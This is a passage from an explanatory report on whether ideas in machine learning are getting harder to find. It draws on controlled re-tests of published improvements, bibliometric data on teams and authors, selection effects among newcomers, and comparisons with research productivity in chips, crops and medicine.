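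Compute in the most compute-intensive image classifiers doubled every 8.7 months, which is a growth rate of 0.96 a year. If investment is the measure of people, the combined input of people and compute grew at (0.35 × 0.27 + 0.14 × 0.96) / 0.49, or 0.47 a year. This shortens the half-life of research productivity from 2.6 years to 1.5 years. The half-life is 11 months if people are measured by the narrow count of authors, and still only about two years if they are measured by programming jobs and degrees.

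This calculation applies elasticities from a study of individual papers to a whole field, and it measures compute in final training runs instead of in experiments. It still greatly reduces the gap between the narrow and broad counts. A half-life of one to two and a half years covers the plausible cases, whether or not compute is included. The narrow count's 13-month half-life is near the fast end of that range and probably exaggerates how quickly research productivity fell.

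## Controlled re-tests of published improvements

Research productivity depends on how much researchers achieved as well as how many there were. A paper may report a large gain over an older method only because its authors tuned their own method's settings (such as the learning rate) more carefully, trained it for longer or built it on a better network. In a controlled re-test, researchers remove these advantages by running both methods again with the same data, similar computing power and equal effort on tuning, then measure how much of the reported gain remains.

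If little of an improvement remains in a controlled re-test, the new idea contributed less than the paper's results suggest. The system usually did achieve the reported score, but most of the improvement came from something else. Re-tests are therefore better evidence about which ideas worked than about how fast the best scores rose.

### An old language model catches up

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs that read text in sequence and carry a memory forward. The first, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. The other two, the recurrent highway network and a design that an automated search had chosen from thousands of candidates, were new in 2016. An automatic tuner adjusted each design's settings and needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

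The table gives results on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Best earlier result at this size | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

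The LSTM had originally trailed the design found by the search by five points, but in the re-test it finished 1.4 points ahead. Melis and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1.0 is large enough to be reliable. The LSTM also did best on a second collection of text, and the three designs were close on a third. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well.

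The LSTM's final score also depended on two ideas that researchers had proposed for language models by 2016, the same year as the two new designs. One was variational dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and keeps the same parts off from word to word. The other was using one table of word representations for both reading and predicting. Removing variational dropout raised perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5, and removing the shared table raised it to 63.2. The earlier LSTM that scored 69.0 already used both, and Melis and colleagues credit the further improvement to careful tuning and a careful choice of the model's details. Researchers were still finding useful ideas, but outside the part of the network that the new designs changed.

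### Metric learning and pruning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so a program can find images resembling a given one. Papers in this area mostly propose new loss functions, the formulas that score a network's mistakes during training. Many reported accuracy more than twice that of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 14 methods published between 2006 and 2019. They used the same network for every method, tuned each one automatically for 50 rounds without access to the test images, and averaged ten final runs. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the right category.

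| Images | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products sold online | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend as roughly flat, which slightly understates the newer methods' gains on cars and products. The largest gain was on cars, where log odds rose by only 0.27 in 12 years, or 0.02 a year. By comparison, the log odds of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.31 a year from 2012 to 2015, although that figure includes the effect of better networks, which Musgrave and colleagues deliberately held constant.

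The reported gains had several causes. A widely cited 2017 paper used a ResNet-50 while its competitors used GoogLeNet, which scored 7.6 points lower on the bird images even before any metric learning. Many papers also reported the best accuracy their models reached on the test images during training. The old methods looked worse than they were. A 2016 implementation of the contrastive loss used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs, and later papers copied its low scores instead of rerunning the method.

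If researchers in other areas also copied weak baselines, gains per paper could stay large while the methods hardly improved. This is another reason to be cautious about the rising gains per paper in the regressions by Besiroglu and colleagues.

Published results on network pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller, were too inconsistent to show how much progress there had been. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reviewed 81 papers. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 of them. Even the reported number of operations that AlexNet needs for one image ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion.

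When Blalock and colleagues plotted the published results that could be compared, later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones. They also pruned more than 800 networks, using simple methods modelled on published ones, and found that the ranking of methods changed with the network, the amount of pruning and the measure of efficiency. This is weaker evidence than the metric learning results, because it leaves open whether later methods were better. Many pruning methods clearly do shrink a network considerably with little loss of accuracy.

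The review also gives unusually direct evidence of researchers repeating old work. Blalock and colleagues found that a well-known 2015 paper had reintroduced a pruning method from 1989, and that a 2019 paper had reintroduced another idea from 1989. Such rediscovery is separate from crowding, the loss that comes from many researchers working at once, but it also reduces what a field gets from its research effort.

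### Changes to the transformer

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind modern language models. Researchers soon proposed many modifications to it, but the most widely used models adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the modifications in one codebase and trained them with fixed settings. Their standard transformer had 223 million parameters, and where they could, they kept each modified version's parameter count or computation roughly equal to the standard one's.

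Most of the modifications did not help. Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished training with a lower loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the standard transformer's 1.838. Only eight lowered it by more than 0.02. Five of these were versions of the gated linear unit, in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part's signal gets through. The other three added many parameters, and the best of them, the Switch Transformer, had 1.1 billion.

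To test whether fixed settings favoured the standard design, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Tuning reduced its loss partway through training from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the standard transformer's 2.182 without extra tuning. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

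Several of the successful modifications, however, came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test, which suggests that methods developed locally had an advantage. Some might work well only in the software their inventors adjusted them for, in which case a test in another codebase would have produced a different list of winners. A gain that depends on one codebase is real but less useful to the rest of the field.

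Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated this kind of test with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 modifications, each in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and measured average accuracy on 12 tests of language understanding and knowledge. They trained the unmodified model three times with different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance.

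Six modifications outscored the standard model by more than this variation would normally produce, six scored worse by more than that, and seven were indistinguishable from it. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two improvements remained statistically significant. One, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in three attempts.

The results at the larger size are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained seven other promising modifications at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the standard model by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, each by more than at 1.2 billion. All seven comparisons use the same single run of the standard model, so an unlucky run would make every modification look better than it is. But if chance variation is about as small at 3 billion parameters as at 1.2 billion, where the standard deviation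 was 0.2 points, an unlucky run is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Several of the modifications that missed the strict threshold at the smaller size probably do help a little.

The standard model in this re-test was also better than the one used in 2021. It already included SwiGLU (a gated linear unit) and RMS normalization (a simpler way of rescaling signals), both of which had done well in the earlier test. Once a successful idea becomes part of the baseline, it no longer counts as an improvement in later re-tests. The standard model can therefore improve steadily even when few new proposals succeed.

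### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Most language models use AdamW, a variant of Adam, a method from 2014. Inventors of newer optimizers often claim that theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, which would at most double algorithmic efficiency.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

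No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest optimizers adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of one parameter at a time, and their speed-up fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, a speed-up of 1.1 times is 14% of a doubling. That would equal about five weeks of progress at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for computer vision, a doubling every nine months.

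A fair comparison is hard to set up. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine kinds of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, and warns that copying AdamW's settings to a new optimizer can put the new one at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues found that the new optimizer Muon beat another, Mars, while a 2025 comparison by Semenov and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the number of words each team processed per training step. Both teams found that some new optimizers beat AdamW, so the gains are real, though smaller than claimed.

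### Old image classifiers with new training recipes

Some re-tests measured how much newer methods could improve an old network. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues added newer training methods one at a time to a 200-layer ResNet. These raised its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 79.0% to 82.2% with no change to the architecture. Two small architectural changes, both from 2018, then raised it to 83.4%, so training methods supplied about three quarters of the total gain.

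The gains depended on one another. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 reduced accuracy by 0.5 points because the network began to memorise its training images. Longer training helped only after Bello and colleagues added methods that discourage memorising. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) also reduced accuracy until they weakened another such method, weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. This change added 1.5 points, the largest gain in the series, and only required adjusting an existing setting.

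In "Revisiting ResNets", retrained and resized versions of the older ResNet design matched the accuracy of EfficientNet, the most efficient model in Hernandez and Brown's series by operation count, while training 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's AI chips. EfficientNet needs fewer operations, but these chips carry out its kind of operation less efficiently.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, did the same for the smaller ResNet-50. It scored 75.3% with its original training recipe and 80.4% with their best one, which ran for 600 epochs. They also developed a recipe for DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many parameters, so a reported gain can be split between architecture and training.

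Suppose a paper compares DeiT-S, which scores 80.4% with its own 300-epoch training recipe, with the published 75.3% for ResNet-50. The gap is 5.1 points, but ResNet-50 reaches 79.9% with a 300-epoch recipe designed for it, so only 0.5 points remain for the architecture. At least 2.8 of the other 4.6 points did not require more computation, because ResNet-50 scored 78.1% with a shorter recipe that used only a little over half of the original computation. That recipe ran for 100 epochs on images with about half as many pixels.

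| Source of the gain | Accuracy | Points | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods, with less computation | 75.3% to 78.1% | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| Longer training and the methods that suit it | 78.1% to 79.9% | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| Newer architecture | 79.9% to 80.4% | 0.5 | 0.03 |

In this example, about a tenth of the gain came from architecture and about half came from training methods that needed no extra computation. The first row also includes a small change to ResNet-50 that later became standard.

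How much of the improvement comes from architecture depends on the training recipe. If both networks use the recipe designed for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scores 79.2%, and the architecture accounts for 1.2 points. If both use ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S scores 79.6%, slightly worse than the older network. On the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, DeiT-S leads by 1.3 points when each network uses its own recipe. The newer architecture is therefore probably better, but on the original test images, training methods contributed far more in every version of the comparison.

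Refinements of the ResNet design show the same pattern. The table shows by how many percentage points three of them beat a plain ResNet-50, first as published and then with Wightman and colleagues' two longest training recipes.

| Refinement | Published results | 600-epoch recipe | 300-epoch recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze-and-Excitation | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| ResNeXt | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-D | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

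Accuracy varies by about 0.1 points between runs, so most of the published advantage has disappeared. The published ResNet-D result also used two newer training methods, which explains part of its large lead. Wightman and colleagues warn that they designed the recipes for the plain ResNet-50, which could put the other networks at a disadvantage. Bello and colleagues did find gains of 0.7 points for Squeeze-and-Excitation and 0.5 for ResNet-D on their larger network.

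### Few useful ideas, or useful ideas elsewhere?

The results for metric learning, transformers and ResNet refinements all suggest that many later ideas added little, as one would expect if easy ideas were becoming scarcer. A researcher who spent 2018 designing a new loss function for metric learning probably achieved a much smaller improvement than the published figures imply.

The retrained ResNets are evidence against a general shortage of useful new methods. Several of the methods used to retrain them, including new ways to distort or mix the training images, date from 2016 to 2019, when records on ImageNet were already rising more slowly. Better training recipes raised ResNet-50's log odds by 0.30 in the six years to 2021. The best networks trained only on ImageNet's own images gained 0.54 over the same period, so better recipes, which a study of new architectures alone would miss, may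 explain about half of that progress.

Training methods may be a less durable kind of progress than architectural changes because, as Bello and colleagues point out, they tend to suit particular tasks. Distorting the training images helps most when a dataset is small, and researchers who train on hundreds of millions of images often leave such methods out. Residual connections, by contrast, spread from image recognition to language models. Two ideas that improve ImageNet accuracy equally can therefore differ greatly in their value to the rest of machine learning.

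These results also can't be generalized to the whole field, because people are more likely to re-test an area when they already doubt its results. Musgrave and colleagues, for example, set out to check whether the claimed advances were true. Suppose that 10% of the reported gain is real in a fifth of research areas and 70% is real in the others. The average for the field would be 58%, but re-testing only the suspect fifth would give an estimate of 10%. Narang and colleagues covered a wide range of modifications, and Zhao and colleagues chose theirs to represent several categories, but neither team drew a random sample.

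The more serious limitation is that nobody has re-tested the ideas from 2012 to 2015 in the same way. These studies show that the yield was low in several areas, but they can't show whether it had fallen. If half of every reported gain is real in every year, correcting for this halves research productivity throughout and leaves its rate of decline unchanged. The decline becomes steeper only if the share that is real shrinks. If that share fell from 80% to 40% over six years, it would add 0.12 log points a year to any decline in the reported gains.

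Melis and colleagues believed something like this had happened. They wrote that effects were large while deep networks were replacing older language models, so even careless comparisons reached the right conclusion, and that effects became much smaller once researchers were comparing deep networks with each other. Their 2017 account was informed, but they didn't measure the earlier effects.

Early comparisons were not necessarily more reliable either. Hernandez and Brown's smoother learning rate schedule often made image classifiers from 2014 onwards look much more efficient, so the early networks were badly tuned too. Musgrave and colleagues cite an audit of image classification methods from as early as 2014.

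The two transformer studies come closest to a repeated measurement. Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements among the more than 40 modifications in the 2021 test, or at most 12%. In their own test, the rate was two in 19, or 11%, and one in 19 if HybridNorm's failure at the larger size is counted. The two tests used different standards of success, and a difference of one or two modifications would change the comparison. This limited evidence suggests that the success rate for new transformer ideas was already low by 2021 and has not clearly fallen since.

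## Bibliometric evidence on teams, authors and citations

Controlled re-tests measure the value of ideas that researchers have already found. Publication records offer some clues about how much learning and labour it took to find them. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, the economist who devised the law of motion for ideas) argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has more to learn before adding anything new. Innovators can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and specialists depend more on teamwork. In the law of motion, this burden of knowledge would count towards the fishing-out effect, even if undiscovered ideas were as plentiful as before.

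*As Science Evolves* gives a formula for the burden of knowledge. A person with time to learn Q of the N existing papers knows a share Q/N of them. If Q is fixed, this share shrinks at the rate the literature grows. In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), Benjamin Jones found that great innovators at the end of the twentieth century were eight years older when they began producing major ideas than those at its beginning.

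A new paradigm can reduce how much researchers need to learn by making older papers unnecessary. A newcomer to image recognition in 2013 could skip much of the work on hand-designed features and had few papers on deep networks to read. If the shift to deep networks in 2012 had this effect, teams and reference lists should have stopped growing for some years, then resumed growing as the new literature accumulated.

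### Team size and reference lists

Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for signs of a growing burden in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. The study, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the literature database Semantic Scholar. Harrison chose 12 long-standing journals and conferences, assuming that each one's standards change little over time, and obtained 5,186 papers. A second sample contained 1,422 papers from the online research archive arXiv, all from 2012 or later and with more than 15 citations.

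The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both samples, and faster in the arXiv papers. Harrison called this good evidence of a growing burden of knowledge. After a reader objected that customs could explain the increases, Harrison conceded that the wording had been "overly strong".

The sample of 12 venues doesn't include NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, or the main computer vision conferences, so it misses much of the deep learning boom. The citation threshold makes the recent papers in the arXiv sample more exceptional than the older ones, because a 2013 paper had a decade to collect citations and a 2023 paper had about a year. If exceptional papers tend to have larger teams, the threshold exaggerates the trend.

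A yearly series for language processing shows the timing better. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), the average paper had 2.53 authors in 2000, 3.26 in 2011, 3.24 in 2018 and 4.32 in 2024. Teams grew by 2.3% a year up to 2011, stayed the same size for seven years, then grew by 4.9% a year. We would expect this pattern if a reset had temporarily lightened the burden. However, *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports nearly the opposite for AI in general, with team size steady from 2005 to 2012 and rising afterwards. Deep learning took over language processing somewhat later than vision, so the dates need not match exactly, but the two series can't both support the same account of 2012.

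Teams have also grown in other sciences. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that the average number of authors per publication across a range of fields rose from four in 1991 to around eight in 2024, or 2.1% a year. In language processing, the average grew 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2024. If larger teams mean that ideas are harder to reach, ideas became harder to reach at about the same pace in language processing as across other fields, so these figures are no evidence of an unusually fast decline in machine learning.

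Larger teams can have other causes too. Experiments came to need far more computing power, and a group may add a member just to keep the hardware running, so the extra author reflects the size of the experiment rather than how much the others had to learn. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the number of authors per NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. They attribute this partly to real collaboration between sites and partly to broader customs about who counts as an author. A better test of the burden would be whether AI researchers now make their first important contribution later in life, but Harrison did not collect ages because it would have meant looking up dates of birth by hand.

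Reference lists in NeurIPS papers grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 55 in 2024. The conference published roughly 50 times as many papers in 2024 as in 1987, so authors had far more work to cite, whether or not they needed to know it. Rangarajan and Krishnan want the conference to exclude "decorative" citations, which support no specific claim.

Some of the burden may come from how researchers write. Between 1987 and 2024, the average score of NeurIPS abstracts on a standard 100-point scale of reading ease fell from about 24 to 13, and about 89% of the acronyms in titles and abstracts appear fewer than ten times. Hard prose makes researchers take longer to reach the frontier, even when knowledge has not deepened. But Rangarajan and Krishnan also had six language models rate the abstracts, and those ratings stayed roughly level until 2022.

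### Papers per author

Harrison's critic, Aaron Scher, proposed comparing the number of papers with the number of researchers, and expected papers to have grown faster. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, have since made this comparison for computer science. They divide each paper equally among its authors, so that

papers = authors × average output per author

average output per author = average number of papers each author appears on / average team size

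If teams double in size and everyone appears on twice as many papers, output per author is unchanged.

Li and colleagues found that growth in the number of authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth in AI papers on arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. A share above 100% means that output per author fell slightly. When they credited each paper only to its first author, the share was 97.4%. Publication lists therefore grew longer mostly because more people shared each paper.

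Scher argued that if papers and researchers grew at the same rate, ideas would be no harder to find, but that follows only if every paper contains the same amount of improvement. Metric learning researchers published new loss functions for years while accuracy in a fair comparison hardly moved, so research productivity can fall steeply even when the flow of papers is steady. Because the ratio of papers to authors stayed steady, improvement per author and per paper fell at nearly the same rate, and it makes little difference whether authors or papers are used as the measure of research input.

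The average also held steady while individual output changed. Between 2021 and 2025, authors who kept publishing raised their output on average, but large numbers of newcomers with lower output pulled the overall average down. For example, if 1,000 authors go from 0.5 to 0.6 papers each per year over four years, and 1,000 newcomers write 0.4 each, the average is still 0.5.

Most of these newcomers had already published elsewhere before their first computer science paper on arXiv, so counts of arXiv authors grow faster than the number of researchers. Much the same happened with the narrow count of deep learning authors when researchers switched methods.

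### Who sets records, and on which topics

*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. It grouped researchers and institutions into communities by co-authorship and other links. Communities were more likely to improve a record if they were hybrid, spanned several institutions and kept working on the benchmark.

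Persistent groups have an advantage partly because they make more attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of setting a record, a group that tries ten times has a 40% chance of setting at least one. But if persistent groups set most of the records, a count that gives occasional authors equal weight will overstate how much the relevant research input grew during a boom. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending their results beyond the benchmarks they chose.

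*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) used software to sort the abstracts of AI papers on arXiv into several hundred topics, then measured how varied the topics were each year. One of its measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares. With ten equally popular topics, the sum is 0.10. If one topic accounts for 55% of the work and the other nine for 5% each, the sum is 0.325, about the same as for three equal topics.

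Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, both by this measure and by another that also accounts for how different the topics are. A third measure, which does not account for how popular each topic is, rose earlier and more smoothly. The main pattern held when Klinger and colleagues changed the definition of AI, the sorting method and the number of papers per year.

The variety of topics grew for five years after 2012, which fits the idea that deep learning opened up new directions. But the topics include applications to medicine and security, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean more ways to improve machine learning methods. The later stagnation in variety is better evidence about crowding. About 60% of the AI papers in the collection, which ends in August 2020, appeared after 2018, so the literature grew 2.5-fold in a short time. Variety increased little over that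 time, so the average topic received many more papers.

Research involving companies was narrower than other research and leaned towards deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation. Klinger and colleagues also found some of the narrowest portfolios at leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, though with wide margins of error. It makes sense for each group to concentrate on the method that works best, but this may use up that method's easy ideas sooner and leave the alternatives unexplored.

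*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* reports that research also became increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the study covered about 40,000 papers in 137 research communities and measured how unevenly each community used the datasets available to it. Some concentration is useful because sharing a dataset makes results easier to compare, but sharing also increases the chance that two groups find the same improvement.

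### Less productive newcomers

Output per head can fall in a growing field because the people who join later are less suited to the work. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of researchers in the United States fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The number of researchers there grew sixfold over that period, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

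They infer ability from earnings. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which in their model means that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Most of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education, which brought in people who would not previously have qualified.

Ignoring the decline in researchers' ability gives a β of 1.8 for the American economy. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for this decline raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, equivalent to lowering β to about 1.0. They estimate that nearly half of the apparent fishing-out effect came from a change in who does research.

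They also argue that Bloom and colleagues' measure of research input, spending divided by wages, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the number of researchers doubles while their average ability and pay both halve. Effective input and total spending stay the same, but dividing spending by the halved average wage makes input appear to double, just as a headcount would.

In an appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report that American inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after controlling for the year of the patent. They caution that the later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able, especially if the burden of knowledge makes early-career work harder.

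The effect could be large in a field that expands quickly. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 5,000 in five years while its technology improves at a constant rate. Research productivity measured by headcount falls by 80%, or 28% a year. The table shows how much of this fall remains after correcting for newcomers who contribute less than the original researchers.

| Newcomer's contribution, relative to an original researcher | Average contribution after five years | Growth in effective input | Corrected yearly fall in research productivity | Corrected half-life |
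|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 5-fold | 28% | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 0.60 | 3-fold | 20% | 3.2 years |
| 25% | 0.40 | 2-fold | 13% | 5.0 years |
| 10% | 0.28 | 1.4-fold | 7% | 10 years |

In the second row, a fivefold increase in people triples the effective input. Fitting a growth model to headcounts would give a λ of 0.68, which would be attributed to crowding even if no two researchers duplicated each other's work. The distinction between selection and crowding matters for later years because, as Ekerdt and Wu point out, selection lowers average ability only while researchers' share of the workforce is rising, whereas crowding gets worse as long as their number grows.

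It isn't clear that newcomers to machine learning were less able. The field's success and high salaries attracted strong people from other disciplines, and someone trained on deep networks from the start may have been more useful than an expert in hand-designed features. Li and colleagues' finding that newcomers publish less is weak evidence that they were less able, since people usually publish less when they are new to a field. Inexperience would still reduce output per researcher during a boom. If a field grows at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year and nobody leaves, 59% of its researchers have joined within the past three years, compared with 9% at a rate of 0.03.

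Selection can also explain only a limited part of the decline over a longer boom. If every newcomer is half as productive as the original researchers, the average can never fall below half its original level, however many people join. The narrow count of deep learning authors in computer vision grew about 580-fold in ten years. With that growth, newcomers who were half as productive would account for only 0.07 of the 0.64 yearly decline in research productivity, and correcting for them would lengthen its half-life from 13 months to about 15. For selection to explain half of the decline, the average researcher in 2022 would have to be 24 times less productive than the average researcher in 2012 because of ability alone, which is hard to believe.

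## Comparison with older fields

Research productivity has also fallen in technologies much older than deep learning, so a decline in machine learning is not surprising, but its speed is unusual. Most of the older fields with good data took between 7 and 21 years to lose half of their research productivity, while image recognition took about one to two and a half years, mainly because people entered the field much faster. Productivity can also fall faster in a young field than in an old one when both follow the same law of motion.

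### Chips, crops, medicine and the American economy

Bloom and colleagues followed the same basic procedure in each field. They measured research output, usually as the growth rate of a technology, and estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. With λ set to 1, β is the rate at which research productivity declines divided by the technology's growth rate.

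"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes the growth rate for computer chips from Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 onwards, a steady 35% a year. By 2014 the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold but the growth rate had not risen, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold.

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured research output by the growth of yields per acre. They estimate that research effort on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell 52-fold. Productivity fell by a larger factor than effort rose because yield growth also fell by more than half.

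"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of drug research by the number of new drugs American regulators approve each year. For cancer and heart disease, it estimates the years of life saved by lower death rates, and measures research input by counting either all scientific publications on the disease or only those on clinical trials. These outputs are not growth rates, so they have no comparable β.

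The table compares the 2017 results for older fields with the estimates for machine learning. For the two rows on training compute, efficiency is assumed to have doubled every nine months throughout, and their values of β also depend on the assumption that λ is 1.

| Field | Years | Research input | Yearly fall in research productivity | Half-life | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Chip companies' research spending | 6.8% | 10 years | 0.2 |
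| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | Spending on seed research | 9.9% | 7 years | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | Spending on seed research | 6.1% | 11 years | 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | Drug companies' research spending | 3.5% | 20 years | |
| Cancer deaths | 1975–2006 | Publications on clinical trials | 5.7% | 12 years | |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | Publications on clinical trials | 7.2% | 10 years | |
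| American economy | 1930–2015 | Investment in intellectual property | 5.3% | 13 years | 3.4 |
| Machine learning benchmarks | up to 2020 | Publications | 4% to 26% | 2.3 to 17 years | |
| ImageNet contest | 2013–2017 | Contest entries | 35% | 1.6 years | |
| Training compute for vision | 2012–2022 | Authors on deep learning for vision | 47% | 1.1 years | 0.7 |
| Training compute for vision | 2012–2018 | Investment in AI companies | 24% | 2.6 years | 0.3 |

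Measured by half-life, research productivity fell several times faster in image recognition than in any of the older fields. But the β for image recognition was closer to that of chips than to that of corn, so each proportional improvement made the next only somewhat harder. Corn research had a longer half-life only because yields improved slowly, so researchers used up ideas slowly.

The older estimates also depend on which research counts as input. Research productivity in cotton fell by 3.4% a year if only seed research counts, but rose by 1.3% a year if research on protecting the crop counts too. For cancer, research productivity halves every 12 years if the input is clinical trials, and every 116 years if it is all publications.

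The choice between a narrow and a broad count of researchers in machine learning has a close parallel in chips. If only Intel's spending is counted, research productivity fell 347-fold, with a half-life of 5 years instead of 10. Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its spending later grew enormously. Bloom and colleagues warn that undercounting early research would exaggerate the decline, so they included older companies such as Fairchild. A count that leaves out vision researchers until they adopt deep learning also undercounts early research.

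The choice of wage series matters less. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculations with two other ways of adjusting research spending for wages. The yearly decline in research productivity is then smaller, at 4.1% or 4.4% for the American economy and 5.8% or 5.6% for chips.

### Why a young field can decline faster

Suppose that research input stays constant, so that any fall in research productivity comes from fishing out. Erdil and colleagues solve the law of motion by moving every term in A to one side. Multiplying both sides of the law by β · A^β gives

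yearly change in A^β = β · θ · I^λ

Nothing on the right changes over time, so A^β rises in a straight line. If A equals 1 at the start and g₀ is the initial growth rate, then

A^β = 1 + β · g₀ · t

growth rate after t years = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

The growth rate first halves after 1/(β · g₀) years. The second halving takes twice as long as the first, and the third takes four times as long as the first. Research productivity falls at the same pace as the growth rate because the number of researchers is fixed.

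Take two fields with the same β of 0.5, one starting with a growth rate of 1.0 a year and the other with 0.05.

| Years since the start | Growth rate of the fast-starting field | Growth rate of the slow-starting field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.043 |
| 14 | 0.125 | 0.037 |
| 38 | 0.050 | 0.026 |

The fast-starting field loses half of its research productivity in two years, while the slow-starting field takes 40 years. After 38 years, the fast-starting field has slowed to 0.05, the same value at which the slow-starting field began. The slow-starting field could therefore be a fast-starting one at a later age. An economist whose data on the fast-starting field began in year 38 would see a gradual decline and miss the steep one before it.

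The equations also limit how fast research productivity can fall when research input is constant. At age t, productivity declines at a rate of β · g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t), which is always less than 1/t. A ten-year-old field with constant input would therefore be losing less than 10% a year, however large its β. If its productivity is falling faster than that, its research input must be growing.

The age effect remains when input grows. If input in the fast-starting field rises at 0.05 a year and λ is 1, research productivity has an average half-life of 3.4 years over the first decade and 9.6 years over the next three decades, even though only the field's age has changed. The second figure is close to what Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

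However, this applies only to fields that start out growing faster than their steady rate, λ · g_I / β, which is 0.10 in this example. In a field that started out growing at 0.05, research productivity would fall at only 0.025 a year at first, and the decline would gradually speed up to 0.05.

In computer vision, the influx of researchers explains more of the gap with older fields than the field's age does, because training efficiency grew at a roughly steady rate. Accuracy better fits the pattern of a field that starts fast, because its growth slowed even as more people worked on it.

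### The early years of older fields

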